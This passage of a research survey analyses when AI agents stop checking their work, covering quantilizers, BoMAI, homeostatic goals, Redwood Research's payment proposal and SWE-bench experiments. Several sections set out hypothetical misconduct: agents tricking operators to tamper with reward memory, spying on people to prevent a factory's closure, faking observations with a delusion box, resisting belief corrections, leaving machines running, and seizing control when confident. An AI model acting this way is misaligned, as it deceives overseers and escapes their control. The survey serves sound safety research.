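Satisficers have a similar problem if the threshold applies after every observation. A commenter asked for a satisficer whose expected utility must never fall below the threshold. Armstrong replied that it would blind itself or switch itself off once satisfied, so that no new evidence could lower its expected utility. If the threshold applies only once, when the agent picks its policy, the agent has no such reason to avoid evidence.

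The doubly bounded design isn't stable under self-modification either. Armstrong imagines three options worth 0, 5 and 10, one of which disappears at random, and an agent that needs an average between 4 and 6. It can succeed by picking 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, for an average of 5. Every consistent ranking of the options gives an average outside the range. Picking at random also works, so an agent might want to erase what it knows about the options' values to make its later self do that. Armstrong expects the design to turn into something else very quickly.

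### Aspirations

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) develops the idea of a target range into a planning algorithm that can track several quantities at once. The user gives the agent an aspiration set of all acceptable combinations of expected totals. One example is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The copying agent's aspiration set could require a success probability of at least 0.95 and an average of at most five comparisons, which would make the limit on checking part of the goal.

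The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It works out which expected totals it could still achieve from each situation. To keep this manageable, it approximates them from the totals of a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities.
2. It selects a few candidate actions and gives each one a target set that the action can achieve. It then draws one at random, with probabilities that put the average inside its current aspiration set.
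3. It carries out the action, sees what situation it is in, and derives a new aspiration set for that situation. The new sets for all the possible situations again have to average out correctly.

Suppose the agent's copy is complete with probability 0.90, a thorough check would raise this to 0.99, and the aspiration is exactly 0.95. The agent runs the check with probability 5/9. If it randomly chooses not to check, its aspiration from then on is 0.90, so it doesn't reconsider the decision. Bad news can also lower its aspiration, and good news can raise it. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid information, and bad news alone doesn't make it look for more evidence.

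Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will fall inside the aspiration set if the set is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct. They also assume that the model has finitely many situations, that none recurs, and that the agent can always tell which one it is in. The model therefore represents the agent's remaining doubt as a known probability that the copy is complete, and the agent doesn't check whether that probability is right. Whatever builds the model still needs a limit on how much evidence it gathers.

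The guarantee also covers only the average. An agent that makes five comparisons on average could still have a 1% chance of making five hundred. Dima and colleagues point out that there are usually many policies that fulfil an aspiration, so the agent can choose among them using heuristic safety criteria that favour conservative behaviour.

But a safety criterion can bring back the original problem if the agent pursues it too hard. The LessWrong entry describes an agent that paints one car pink while trying to minimize its other effects on the world. Such an agent could never be certain that it had no side effects. A copying agent of this kind might be satisfied with its copy and still spend years studying whether heat from the disk had disturbed anything in the building. The criterion for side effects therefore needs a stopping point too.

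### Penalties for excess

Animals have to keep their temperature and blood sugar near a certain level, and too much can be as harmful as too little. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) builds safety tests for AI agents around this principle, called homeostasis. The tests take place in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. Bounded objectives have a level to maintain, while objectives without a natural limit have diminishing returns, so each further unit is worth less than the last.

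A simple homeostatic score for *x* paperclips with a target of *x*\* is −(*x* − *x*\*)². Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(x-x^*)^2\big]=-\text{Var}(x)-\big(\mathbb{E}[x]-x^*\big)^2$$

An agent that can add or remove paperclips will adjust the pile until its best estimate of the number equals the target, which makes the last term zero. The variance remains, so the agent loses utility just by being unsure how many paperclips it has. This gives it a reason to count them, even though a penalty for excess removes its reason to make extra ones.

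However, small remaining uncertainty matters far less to the homeostatic agent than to one that scores 1 for exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. Suppose both agents start with a standard deviation of 100 paperclips, and each count halves it. After five counts, the homeostatic agent has removed 99.9% of its expected loss. If errors follow a normal distribution, the all-or-nothing agent still has only about a 13% chance of having exactly a million, so further counting could raise its expected score from about 0.13 to nearly 1.

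Under the homeostatic score, an agent with other needs will soon turn to them. Suppose it also has ten unfilled orders, with a target of zero and the same squared penalty, and that filling an order takes as long as one count. The fifth count would improve its score by 29, filling the first order by 19, and the sixth count by 7.3, so the agent counts five times and then starts filling orders. When only four orders are left, filling another would improve the score by 7, so the agent makes its sixth count first.

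So homeostasis postpones the remaining checks, and it ends them only if new needs keep arising, as hunger does. If every other need stayed satisfied and counting used no resources, the agent would keep halving its uncertainty. It could also build a helper to count while it attended to the orders, and the balance among its own needs wouldn't limit how hard the helper worked.

### Drawing from actions that people trust

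Jessica Taylor's quantilizer instead makes extreme actions unlikely. It needs a trusted distribution over actions, γ, which could describe how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution and picks from it at random, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

The table shows what a quantilizer with *q* = 10% might do after making a copy, if checks are free and each one makes success slightly more likely.

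| Action | Careful person | Quantilizer, *q* = 10% | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the copy alone | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| compare the folders once | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| compare them twice | 9% | 90% | 0 |
| compare them four times | 0.9% | 9% | 0 |
| compare them a thousand times | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| *Average number of comparisons* | *1.5* | *12* | *1,000* |

The quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/*q* times as often as the trusted distribution does. If *Q*(*a*) is its probability of taking action *a*, and *c*(*a*) is any cost that is never negative, it follows that

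$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the person's when *q* is 10%, and at most 100 times when *q* is 1%. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is. The number of comparisons can count as a cost, so the bound also limits how much evidence the agent gathers, to about 15 comparisons on average in the example.

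This limit holds if the agent draws a complete plan once. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and an agent can face the choice of whether to check again many times. Suppose that after every comparison a careful person stops 90% of the time and runs another 10% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% that draws a complete plan runs about 1.1 further comparisons on average, ten times as many as the person. If the quantilizer draws again after every comparison, the top 10% always consists of "run another", so it never stops.

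The quantilizer makes no special effort to remove its remaining doubt about its copy, but its designers face uncertainty about the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, asks where such distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their average error. It also warns that a designer can keep improving performance by lowering *q* until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. With *q* at 0.1%, the quantilizer in the table makes a thousand comparisons every time, just like the maximiser. The bound also covers only the action that the agent draws, so any research it does to rank the actions more accurately needs a separate limit.

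In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined when quantilization beats its two extremes, imitating people and maximising the stated score. Carey treats true performance as the stated score plus an unstated part. If the unstated part can be very bad but not very good, quantilization gives the best guarantee. If it can be very good but not very bad, either imitation or maximisation gives a better one. If it can be very good or very bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

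Carey also trained agents on three simple games with flawed scores. One game rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers outperformed the maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping robot game, at *q* = 1%, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The experiments are small and concern misleading scores, so they support the general idea of limited optimisation more than any claim about when an agent stops checking.

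Writers disagree about whether a quantilizer would remain one. MIRI argues that although building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice, it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing the job to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it. *Embedded Agency* replies, in effect, that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both can be right, because the 1/*q* bound makes such a rewrite improbable if it is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, but nothing in the rule makes the agent protect the rule itself. And delegation wouldn't be unlikely under a distribution drawn from people who routinely hand such jobs to powerful software.

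### Short episodes and fading exploration

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an agent that still maximises reward but is limited in what it can affect. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output and gives it rewards. It works in episodes with a time limit and maximises only its reward in the current one. If the operator tries to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and any remaining rewards are zero, so the agent's rewards for the episode are fixed before its actions can affect the outside world.

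If BoMAI had the copying job, it would have no reason to learn about a clean-up script that runs after the episode ends. It also plans as if its most probable model of the world were true, so it doesn't run checks just to decide between rival models. It might still check something that this model leaves uncertain, such as the state of the disk, if the result could increase its reward before the episode ends.

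Learning about the world in general happens in separate exploratory episodes, in which a human mentor picks all the actions. Before each episode, the agent calculates its expected information gain, IG, which measures how far it expects an exploratory episode to change its beliefs about the world and about the mentor. It then explores with probability

$$p=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot\text{IG}\}$$

where the designer chooses the constant η.

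Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum. If the agent explores with probability *p* in an episode, and IG is the expected information gain from exploring, then the episode's expected gain is at least *p* × IG. Since *p* is at most η × IG, the expected gain is at least *p*²/η. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, and it can't expect to remove more than that. By the agent's own estimate, the expected sum of the squares is therefore at most η times its initial uncertainty.

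The theorem guarantees that exploration fades, but allows it to continue forever. If the probability of exploring in episode *i* were 1/*i*, the squares of these probabilities would have a finite sum, as the theorem requires. But the agent would explore about 14 times in its first million episodes, 21 times in its first billion, and so on without limit. This is the same logarithmic growth as in Lai and Robbins's result about learners that seek the best option. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with the agent's performance. Exploration would then end because people had applied their own sufficiency threshold.

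With BoMAI, some of the agent's uncertainty is about the operator instead of its own work. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, so correct work earns reward only to the extent that the operator can recognise it as correct. An agent that was sure its copy was correct could still gain by learning what the operator would find convincing.

The agent may also be unsure whether its reward is the number that the operator enters or the number that the computer stores. The two have always matched, so past evidence can't show which one is the reward. If it is the stored number, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside the room that later tampers with the computer's memory. Cohen and colleagues respond by giving less prior probability to models that need more memory to predict events within an episode, on the assumption that modelling the outside world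 as well as the room takes extra memory. With a severe enough penalty, the agent will probably come to favour harmless models. However, this guarantee applies only in the long run, and no computer could run the algorithm, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world many times.

### Paying an AI what it cheaply wants

These designs all concern the goal that people intended the agent to have. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) deals with unintended goals that an AI picks up in training, such as a desire for high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers could satisfy some of these goals using almost no resources. The paper proposes that they do so if this doesn't make the AI much less useful or more ambitious, and for as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

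Developers first choose a neutral outcome that the AI will get if they catch it, such as no payment, and a satiation fraction, which is 0.99 in the main example. They then run honest experiments to find a payment *S*, which might be a reward or some money, that makes the AI roughly indifferent between two offers:

- *S* for certain, perhaps with a small bonus for good work
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome

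During real work, the AI receives *S* whenever it appears to cooperate. On a scale where the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and its favourite cheap outcome is worth 1, *S* is worth 0.99. An AI with only cheap preferences would therefore try to seize control only if it thought its chance of success was above 99%.

This calculation assumes that the AI trusts the developers. If it gives probability *t* to receiving the payment, cooperation is worth only 0.99*t*, so Redwood Research multiplies the satiation fraction by the AI's trust. An AI that doubts it will be paid may value evidence about the developers. The table shows how much an AI with a 10% chance of getting its favourite outcome by subversion would gain from finding out for certain whether the developers will pay.

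| Trust in being paid | Cooperates if subversion would succeed less often than | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 89% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 0.089 |

As long as the AI would cooperate without further evidence, the value of finding out whether the payment is coming is its distrust, 1 − *t*, multiplied by its chance of successful subversion. An AI with no chance of subverting the developers would act the same whether or not it expected the payment, so finding out would be worth nothing to it. An AI therefore has more reason to investigate its developers as it becomes more capable of acting against them. A payment of 0.99 may keep it from taking risks, but a capable AI that maximises its expected payoff would still run any harmless check that used no resources.

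Evidence of past payments may not settle the AI's doubt either. Redwood Research notes that developers have great influence over what an AI believes, so the AI might reasonably suspect that they planted its memory of those payments. The proposed remedy is for developers to keep every promise, even in experiments, and to build systems that make their commitments credible.

Redwood Research acknowledges most of the proposal's other limits. An AI may also have ambitions that are hard to satisfy. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the 90% leaves the AI driven by its desire for power, though still strongly averse to getting caught. An AI may also overestimate its chances of success, and a superintelligent one might be right to be confident. Redwood Research doesn't expect the scheme to work indefinitely as AIs become more powerful.

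Developers also have to discover what the AI wants. In a trial of two conversations, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus mostly denied having such preferences. It reluctantly chose a charity donation in one and refused to choose in the other. Two conversations are too few to tell whether it was hiding preferences.

A satisfied AI may work less hard. If it used to keep fixing its code after ten failed tests because it wanted a high score, it might give up sooner once it is satisfied. More training could restore its persistence, but might also leave it dissatisfied with any reward that is easy to give.

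### The case against lazy AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think that trying to make a very capable AI robustly lazy would probably fail. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask readers to imagine someone who hates doing more work than necessary and sees a good chance to create a hard-working servant. That person's laziness is a reason to create the servant. Someone who merely stopped when the job was done might also create it, if that were about as easy as doing the job. A shorter *If Anyone Builds It* page, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing itself of its laziness if there were a sufficiently lazy way to do it.

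This is Armstrong's argument again, and how far it applies depends on the design. It applies fully to a homeostatic agent, which could have a servant for each of its needs. It also applies to an aspiration-based agent whose model predicts that the servant will bring the expected totals into the target range. A quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely to build the servant as a person would be. BoMAI gains nothing from a servant that starts work after its episode ends.

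Yudkowsky and Soares's objection about training is harder to answer. Developers could train an AI to talk and act like a lazy person, and at great expense they could penalise it for doing too much in thousands of practice problems. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would change the AI only superficially, and that the change would wear off as the AI became able to do things like cure cancer. They cite no experiment, relying instead on their claim that forceful planning is more stable than restrained planning. But most of the designs leave the objection unanswered, because they specify a decision rule without saying how to train a large network to follow it. Carey did train networks to behave approximately like quantilizers, by having them imitate only the best demonstrations, but the networks for two of the three games were tiny, with twenty nodes in a layer.

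Yudkowsky and Soares also expect companies to avoid lazy AI because customers want persistent agents, which makes lazy AI less profitable. They cite OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as an example of the tenacity that companies are selling. Redwood Research similarly worries that developers would reduce or stop the payments if satisfied AIs did worse work. But commercial pressure both encourages and limits checking. A customer who wants a folder copied will be annoyed by an agent that never compares the copy with the original, and also by one that charges for comparing them a hundred times.

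## When a goal counts as finished

A customer may want a folder copied as soon as possible, by noon, once a week, or in a way that lasts for years. In each case, the agent can copy the folder and still have doubts about the result. Those doubts give it a reason to learn more only if it could still use what it learns to better meet the goal. That often depends more on the time frame the goal implies than on how much the agent must achieve.

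### As soon as possible

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The agent doesn't need to improve its own thinking or invent new technology to do this, and Gallow argues that doing so would be irrational because it would delay the delivery.

This rules out long research projects, but the agent can still use knowledge that saves more time than it takes to get. Suppose a trip to the nearer shop takes ten minutes, with a 70% chance of finding milk there, and a trip to the farther shop takes twenty minutes and always succeeds. If the agent tries the nearer shop first, delivery takes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 minutes on average. If it already knew whether the nearer shop had milk, the average would be 13 minutes, so it will phone the shop if the call takes less than three minutes.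 However much there is to learn, the agent will never plan to spend more than 16 minutes on average learning before delivery, because it could have delivered the milk by then.

Gallow also argues that anyone who expects a superintelligence to acquire technology or better thinking with very little downside is making a claim about its desires, because a downside is something an agent doesn't want. The milk agent's goal makes delay a downside however capable the agent is, although a more capable agent could learn more in each minute.

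But studying can't delay the milk once it is in the fridge, so the agent might deliver it first and then put everything it has into confirming that it did. This would be worthwhile only if the agent could still fix a failed delivery. Suppose an immediate delivery scores 1, the score halves with each hour of delay, and the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded. If a replacement could arrive half an hour after the original order, it would score about 0.7, so a perfect check is worth about 0.007. Ten hours later, the same check is worth only about 0.00001, because a replacement would arrive so late. If the only shop has closed for good, the check is worth nothing, even though the agent is as uncertain as before.

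The value of checking never quite reaches zero while a replacement is possible, because "as soon as possible" makes late milk better than no milk. So an agent that gives no weight to effort could go on checking, as in Bostrom's example. It might instead fetch a second quart without checking, because looking in the fridge would delay the replacement if the first quart were missing. Gallow's point about delay then counts against checking even after delivery, but the agent may deliver many extra quarts.

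### Deadlines

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* formally defines a fixed deadline. A qualifying action earns the same utility at any time before the deadline, and nothing the agent does afterward affects utility. Under this definition, a deadline is mainly a feature of the agent's utility function rather than its surroundings.

Under the first condition, Gallow's reason for the agent to hurry no longer applies. Suppose the customer orders the milk at noon and wants it by one o'clock, and the agent needs at most thirty minutes to try both shops. It can spend the other thirty inspecting its van or studying the traffic, because any delivery by one o'clock gets the same score. So an agent with a deadline can learn more before delivery than one told to be quick.

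A deadline also doesn't limit how hard an agent works or how much evidence it gathers in the time available. Arbital's broomstick, for example, had until one o'clock. If a folder comparison takes twenty minutes and finds 90% of the remaining faults, one machine can make three comparisons in an hour and reduce a doubt of 0.01 to 0.00001. An agent with fifty machines can make 150 comparisons in that hour, and if it loses nothing by borrowing machines, it will borrow as many as it can. A short deadline makes it borrow them sooner.

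After the deadline, further evidence has no value to the agent. It may be only 99.9% sure that the cauldron was full at one o'clock, and it may be able to find out, but it can no longer change whether the cauldron was full then.

This assumes that the agent is certain the deadline has passed, but Cromwell's rule excludes certainty about the time as well as about the cauldron. If the broomstick assigns a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is fast and one o'clock has yet to come, another check could still be worth up to 0.001 × 0.000001, or one billionth. A maximiser with no reason to stop would check again for that gain.

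One way round this is to limit the agent's own steps instead of clock time. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, distinguishes "model time" from "calendar time". For example, a model might learn to finish an assistant's task within 100 clicks or keystrokes, because each training episode allowed that many. Such a limit restricts the amount of work as well as its duration, unless the agent uses a click to start a much larger program. *Scheming AIs* also gives a reason to expect models to care about what happens after an episode, since making them indifferent to it takes extra work. So a developer can't assume that a model trained on tasks with deadlines will have a goal that ends at the deadline.

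### Indifference after the deadline

Even an agent that is certain the deadline has passed has no reason to stop, because checking, waiting and everything else it could do now score the same. An agent that preferred to stop would rank doing nothing above the alternatives. Arbital points out that nothing in the broomstick's goal prevents it from destroying the world after one o'clock.

If an agent's goal leaves it indifferent between actions, something else has to determine what it does. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study theoretical agents that break ties lexicographically, which for words means dictionary order. If such an agent had two equally good actions named "check" and "wait", it would check forever because "check" comes first in the dictionary. A trained agent might instead continue its habitual behavior. A very weak preference for saving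 electricity would make the agent stop checking, and a very weak preference for new information would make it continue.

An agent that is indifferent to what happens after its deadline may also leave work running. If it set fifty machines to comparing folders before the deadline, it had no reason to program them to stop, and it has no reason to switch them off afterwards.

A designer could break the tie by subtracting a small amount of utility for every action. With the doubtful clock, this penalty would have to exceed one billionth and apply to the machines' actions as well as the agent's own. Rewarding the agent for having everything switched off instead would give it another fact to verify.

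### Every year

Suppose an agent has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. After thousands of recounts, the chance that this year's total is wrong might be one in a billion. The agent could turn the whole planet into computers to look for a mistake, but this might cause a geological disaster or provoke people into fighting back, and either could end production and make the agent miss its target in later years. If each successful year scores 1 and fifty more years remain, a check that removes the one-in-a-billion doubt is worth making only if its chance of ending production is below one in fifty billion.

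That is a good argument against drastic checks, but not against safe ones. If the agent can recount its paperclips in a locked warehouse without risking next year's output, and it gives no weight to effort, it will keep recounting until the year ends.

Once the year is over, the agent can't change that year's total, so a past mistake matters only as a clue to something that could go wrong again. Such clues are more valuable when the goal repeats every year. A hidden fault with a 0.1% chance of causing failure each year leads to an expected 0.05 failures over fifty years, so finding and fixing it is worth fifty times as much as it would be for a single year.

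The agent may even have a reason to take drastic steps to investigate future threats. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people close the factory for good. The agent can expect about 39 successful years out of fifty. If it spied on everyone who might close the factory, it could prevent every later attempt, but there is a 10% chance that they would discover the spying at the start and close the factory immediately. Spying gives it an expected 0.9 × 50 = 45 successful years, so it spies. The agent didn't tear up the planet to check last year's count because that would have endangered future output, but here it takes a large risk to protect future output.

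An exchange about Gallow's work concerns how much of the future a goal covers. Gallow models an agent with random desires, where how much it likes one possible history of the world is independent of how much it likes another. In this model, any two acts are equally likely to be the better one. When Gallow posted a draft online as *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader objected that improving your abilities is useful mainly because it puts you in a better position later, which a model of a single choice leaves out. The reader described a world lasting a million steps, in which better technology makes every later action more powerful, and expected that acquiring it early would be the better choice for most random goals.

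Gallow answered that the result about pairs also holds for complete plans, if the agent chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it. Plans that begin by acquiring power have an advantage because there are more of them, but they also tend to leave more to chance, and Gallow had no idea which effect would be larger in the reader's world. The reader replied that comparing pairs doesn't show how the best plans begin. Suppose there are four equally promising plans and three of them start with learning. Each plan is as likely to be better than any other as to be worse, yet there is a 75% chance that the best one starts with learning.

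Learning is much more useful to an agent that must make paperclips for fifty years than to one that must deliver a single quart of milk. The milk agent has only a few minutes to use what it learns before delivery, while the paperclip agent can use what it learns this year in all the years that follow.

### Keeping a car red

If an agent has to keep a car red, as in the example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the goal remains unfinished for as long as the car has to stay red. How much the agent needs to know depends on how a lapse would affect its score.

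Suppose that the agent loses 1 for each day the car is another colour. On any given day there is a probability λ that someone repaints it, and the agent can restore the red at once when it notices. Each inspection lowers its score by *c*. If it inspects the car every *T* days, a repainted car goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average, so the average loss per day is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}+\frac{c}{T},\qquad\text{which is lowest when}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}$$

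If someone repaints the car about once in a thousand days and each inspection carries a penalty of 0.002, the agent should inspect it every two days indefinitely. If the penalty falls to a hundredth of that, the agent should inspect ten times as often. For the one-off copy, where each check found 90% of the remaining faults, the same reduction added only two checks in total. A lower penalty therefore increases checking much more when the goal is to maintain something.

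The agent needs even more knowledge if the score is 1 when the car *never* stops being red and 0 otherwise. With a constant risk of one in a million per day, it has about a 69% chance of keeping the car red for a thousand years and no chance of keeping it red forever. To have any chance of that, it must keep reducing the daily risk fast enough that all the risks add up to a finite total. If it halved the risk every year, its chance of succeeding forever would be about 99.9%, but it might have to anticipate stranger and stranger threats. Once the car has been blue for even a minute, though, the agent has failed for good and nothing it could learn would help.

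Danger can also stop an agent from learning while its goal is still open. Ring and Orseau describe a survival agent, whose goal is to keep its own program unchanged. It benefits from exploring, because it can plan better when it knows what might threaten it. But suppose one action deletes its program for a step. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries the action again. If the action later becomes harmless, or even useful, the agent won't find out.

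### Goals about evidence

All of these goals are about the state of the world, such as milk in a fridge or the colour of a car. A goal can also be about what the agent observes, which changes what evidence is useful for.

Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Their goal-seeking agent can succeed only once, when its observations match a certain pattern, and the score for success halves with every step it takes. Suppose the copying agent's goal were to *see* a report that the copy is complete. If honest copying takes 20 steps and faking a report takes 3, faking is the better plan if the agent thinks the box has more than a 2³⁻²⁰ chance of working, or about 1 in 131,000. The agent has a reason to study its own sensors until it sees the fake report. It has then met its goal and has no use for further evidence, even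 if the disk is empty.

Some agents still need to learn after taking a similar shortcut. An agent that maximises a continuing reward signal can set the signal to its maximum, but then it has to keep it there. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also alter the agent's program, such an agent will, under some simplifying conditions, behave just like the survival agent. To keep its reward at the maximum, it needs to know about anything that could interfere with its program. Their goal-seeking agent has to replace its real observations to fake success, but it may need those observations to stay safe. They suggest that it might first look for a safe situation, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

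In Ring and Orseau's analysis, only the agent whose goal is knowledge doesn't consistently deceive itself. It gains little from the delusion box because it can learn little about the outside world from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best suited for building a general AI, although its goal is the least modest of the four they compare. They acknowledge that their arguments aren't complete proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the qualification that the agent may prefer real observations if it can't predict the environment and the box can't produce every observation at random with equal probability. A box that produced pure noise could keep surprising the agent without helping it learn anything.

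Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a different remedy, defining the goal in terms of the world. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then uses that model to score the state of the world. Faking an observation doesn't help, because the model predicts that faking it will leave the world unchanged and the agent less well informed.

In Hibbard's first example, the agent has to match its action to a hidden switch, whose setting it can work out from two signals. The system usually follows a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of a random deviation at each step. If the agent replaced the signals with its own inputs, it would lose track of the deviations. After a hundred steps it would guess correctly only about 66% of the time, and its accuracy would fall towards 50%, so it leaves the signals alone. Hibbard demonstrates this with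 examples and doesn't prove it for agents in general.

Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything and gains nothing by continuing to observe. In the example, if the switch never deviated from its pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern could match the switch forever without observing it.

An agent with a goal about the world therefore still has reason to care about the truth, but the endless-verification argument applies to it. If the goal is instead about observations, the agent can stop searching once it has the right ones, though they may misrepresent the world.

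*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines an intermediate design, in which the agent's reward depends on its beliefs about the world. Designers can set up the reward so that the agent receives it only when it is clear that the task is complete. The agent then has a reason to produce evidence of completion, if such evidence is possible.

Rewarding an agent for being confident can make evidence valuable even when the agent can't act on it. A perfect check was worth nothing to the copying agent once someone had wiped the original folder. Suppose instead that the agent receives a reward of 1 once it is at least 99.9% sure that the copy is complete. It is now 99% sure, so without a check it gets nothing. A perfect check has a 99% chance of confirming that the copy is complete, so it is worth 0.99. After a good result, the agent has its reward and no reason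 to check again. The reward has a built-in sufficiency threshold, with δ = 0.001.

Such an agent might gain by changing how it forms beliefs instead of by checking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* finds that an agent that considers future changes to its predictive model may want to preserve the model so that its later selves pursue the same objective. Preserving it would prevent self-deception, but the agent might also resist corrections to its beliefs. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use has no such reason to influence the model. Even then, if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs incorrectly, the agent could collect the reward by reaching a belief that wrongly counts as success.

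The table assumes an agent that gives no weight to effort.

| Goal | What remains worth learning | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver as soon as possible | Shortcuts before delivery; afterwards, whether the delivery failed | When no failure could be put right |
| Succeed by a deadline | Anything that raises the chance of success in time | At the deadline, if the agent is sure that it has passed |
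| Succeed every year | This year's faults and future threats; past results only as clues | At the end of the last year |
| Maintain a state | New damage and new threats | When the term ends, a lapse is final or learning is too dangerous |
| See a certain observation once | How to produce or fake it | When the observation appears |
| Reach a set level of confidence | Whether the task is complete, even if nothing could fix it | When confidence reaches that level |

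## Whether trained AI agents stop when they know enough

An agent that reasoned exactly as decision theory prescribes would stop at the points in that table. Most AI agents in use today are language models, neural networks that developers train to produce text and then train further with rewards. Nobody writes a utility function into them, so we can only find out by experiment whether they behave like the agents in the arguments. Researchers have found some that keep checking long after they have the right answer, and others that stop while their work is still wrong.

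### Homeostatic goals in long simulations

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave homeostatic goals to two small language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model went through each 100-step simulation ten times. At every step, the model read the current levels and its reward, then chose how much to consume. The reward fell if a level was too high or too low.

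Both models mostly kept a single level near its target, but when they had to maintain two independent levels, each with a target of 100, they sometimes drove one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about forty steps, then began to overconsume one resource and finished 227 above the target. In another, it raised its consumption by five units at almost every step from step 31 onward and finished 10,978 above the target.

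Another simulation had two stocks with diminishing returns and let the model divide ten units between them at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same stock from step 11 to the end. Telling the models to balance the two stocks helped, but GPT-4o mini still made the same mistake in one run, starting at step 6. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about these experiments by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that a model that goes wrong in this way usually doesn't recover.

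It is hard to say how often this happened. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the failures systematic and note that some runs succeeded to the end, but they aimed to illustrate patterns and published no failure rates. Ten runs would also give only a rough estimate. A model that failed in five of them could plausibly have a true failure rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

These runs tested consumption, and they don't support the endless-verification argument, because the model read its exact distance from the target at every step. When it was thousands of units over, there was no uncertainty left to reduce. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that consumption may run away because the model copies its own recent actions instead of following its instructions, or because it falls back on a tendency to maximise that it learned in training. A revised abstract of *BioBlue* favours the copying explanation,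 but leaves open why the problem appears only with several objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also mention continuing tests in the gridworlds that Pihlakas designed, which may point to partly similar weaknesses in agents trained by standard reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward.

Designers can take the experiments as a warning that a model can understand a satiable goal, pursue it properly for forty steps and then stop treating it as satiable. The experiments don't show whether larger or newer models do the same.

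### Checking after the fix is right

A programmer repairing software is in a position closer to the copying agent's, because they can finish a repair without knowing that it works. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) studied five language models on SWE-bench, a family of test sets made from real faults in public software projects. A repair counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The researchers saved the agent's code after every step and later ran the hidden tests on each version, without showing the agent the results, to find when it first had a correct repair.

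In successful runs, the two most closely studied models continued working after the repair was already correct. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 took a median of 54% of its steps after that point, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna took 36%. Across the models whose later steps were classified, agents spent 48–63% of those steps on verification, such as running tests and writing new ones, and another 15–29% on reading files and reviewing changes.

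This looks a little like Bostrom's agent recounting its paperclips, except that in nearly all successful runs these agents stopped on their own. Only 1–4% of those runs in each setting reached a limit on steps or text.

The extra steps were also less wasteful than they look in hindsight. On the Python tasks, Qwen3-Coder's first edit was correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct repair, but more than half of its runs never reached one, so its first edit was correct in only about 36% of all tasks. An agent that has just made such an edit and can't see the hidden tests has good reason to doubt it. The table extends this calculation to the other main settings.

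| Model and tasks | Tasks solved | Tasks where the first edit was already correct | Median share of steps after the first correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Python | 44% | about 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, nine languages | 22% | about 16% | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Python | 56% | about 41% | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, nine languages | 48% | about 25% | 54% |

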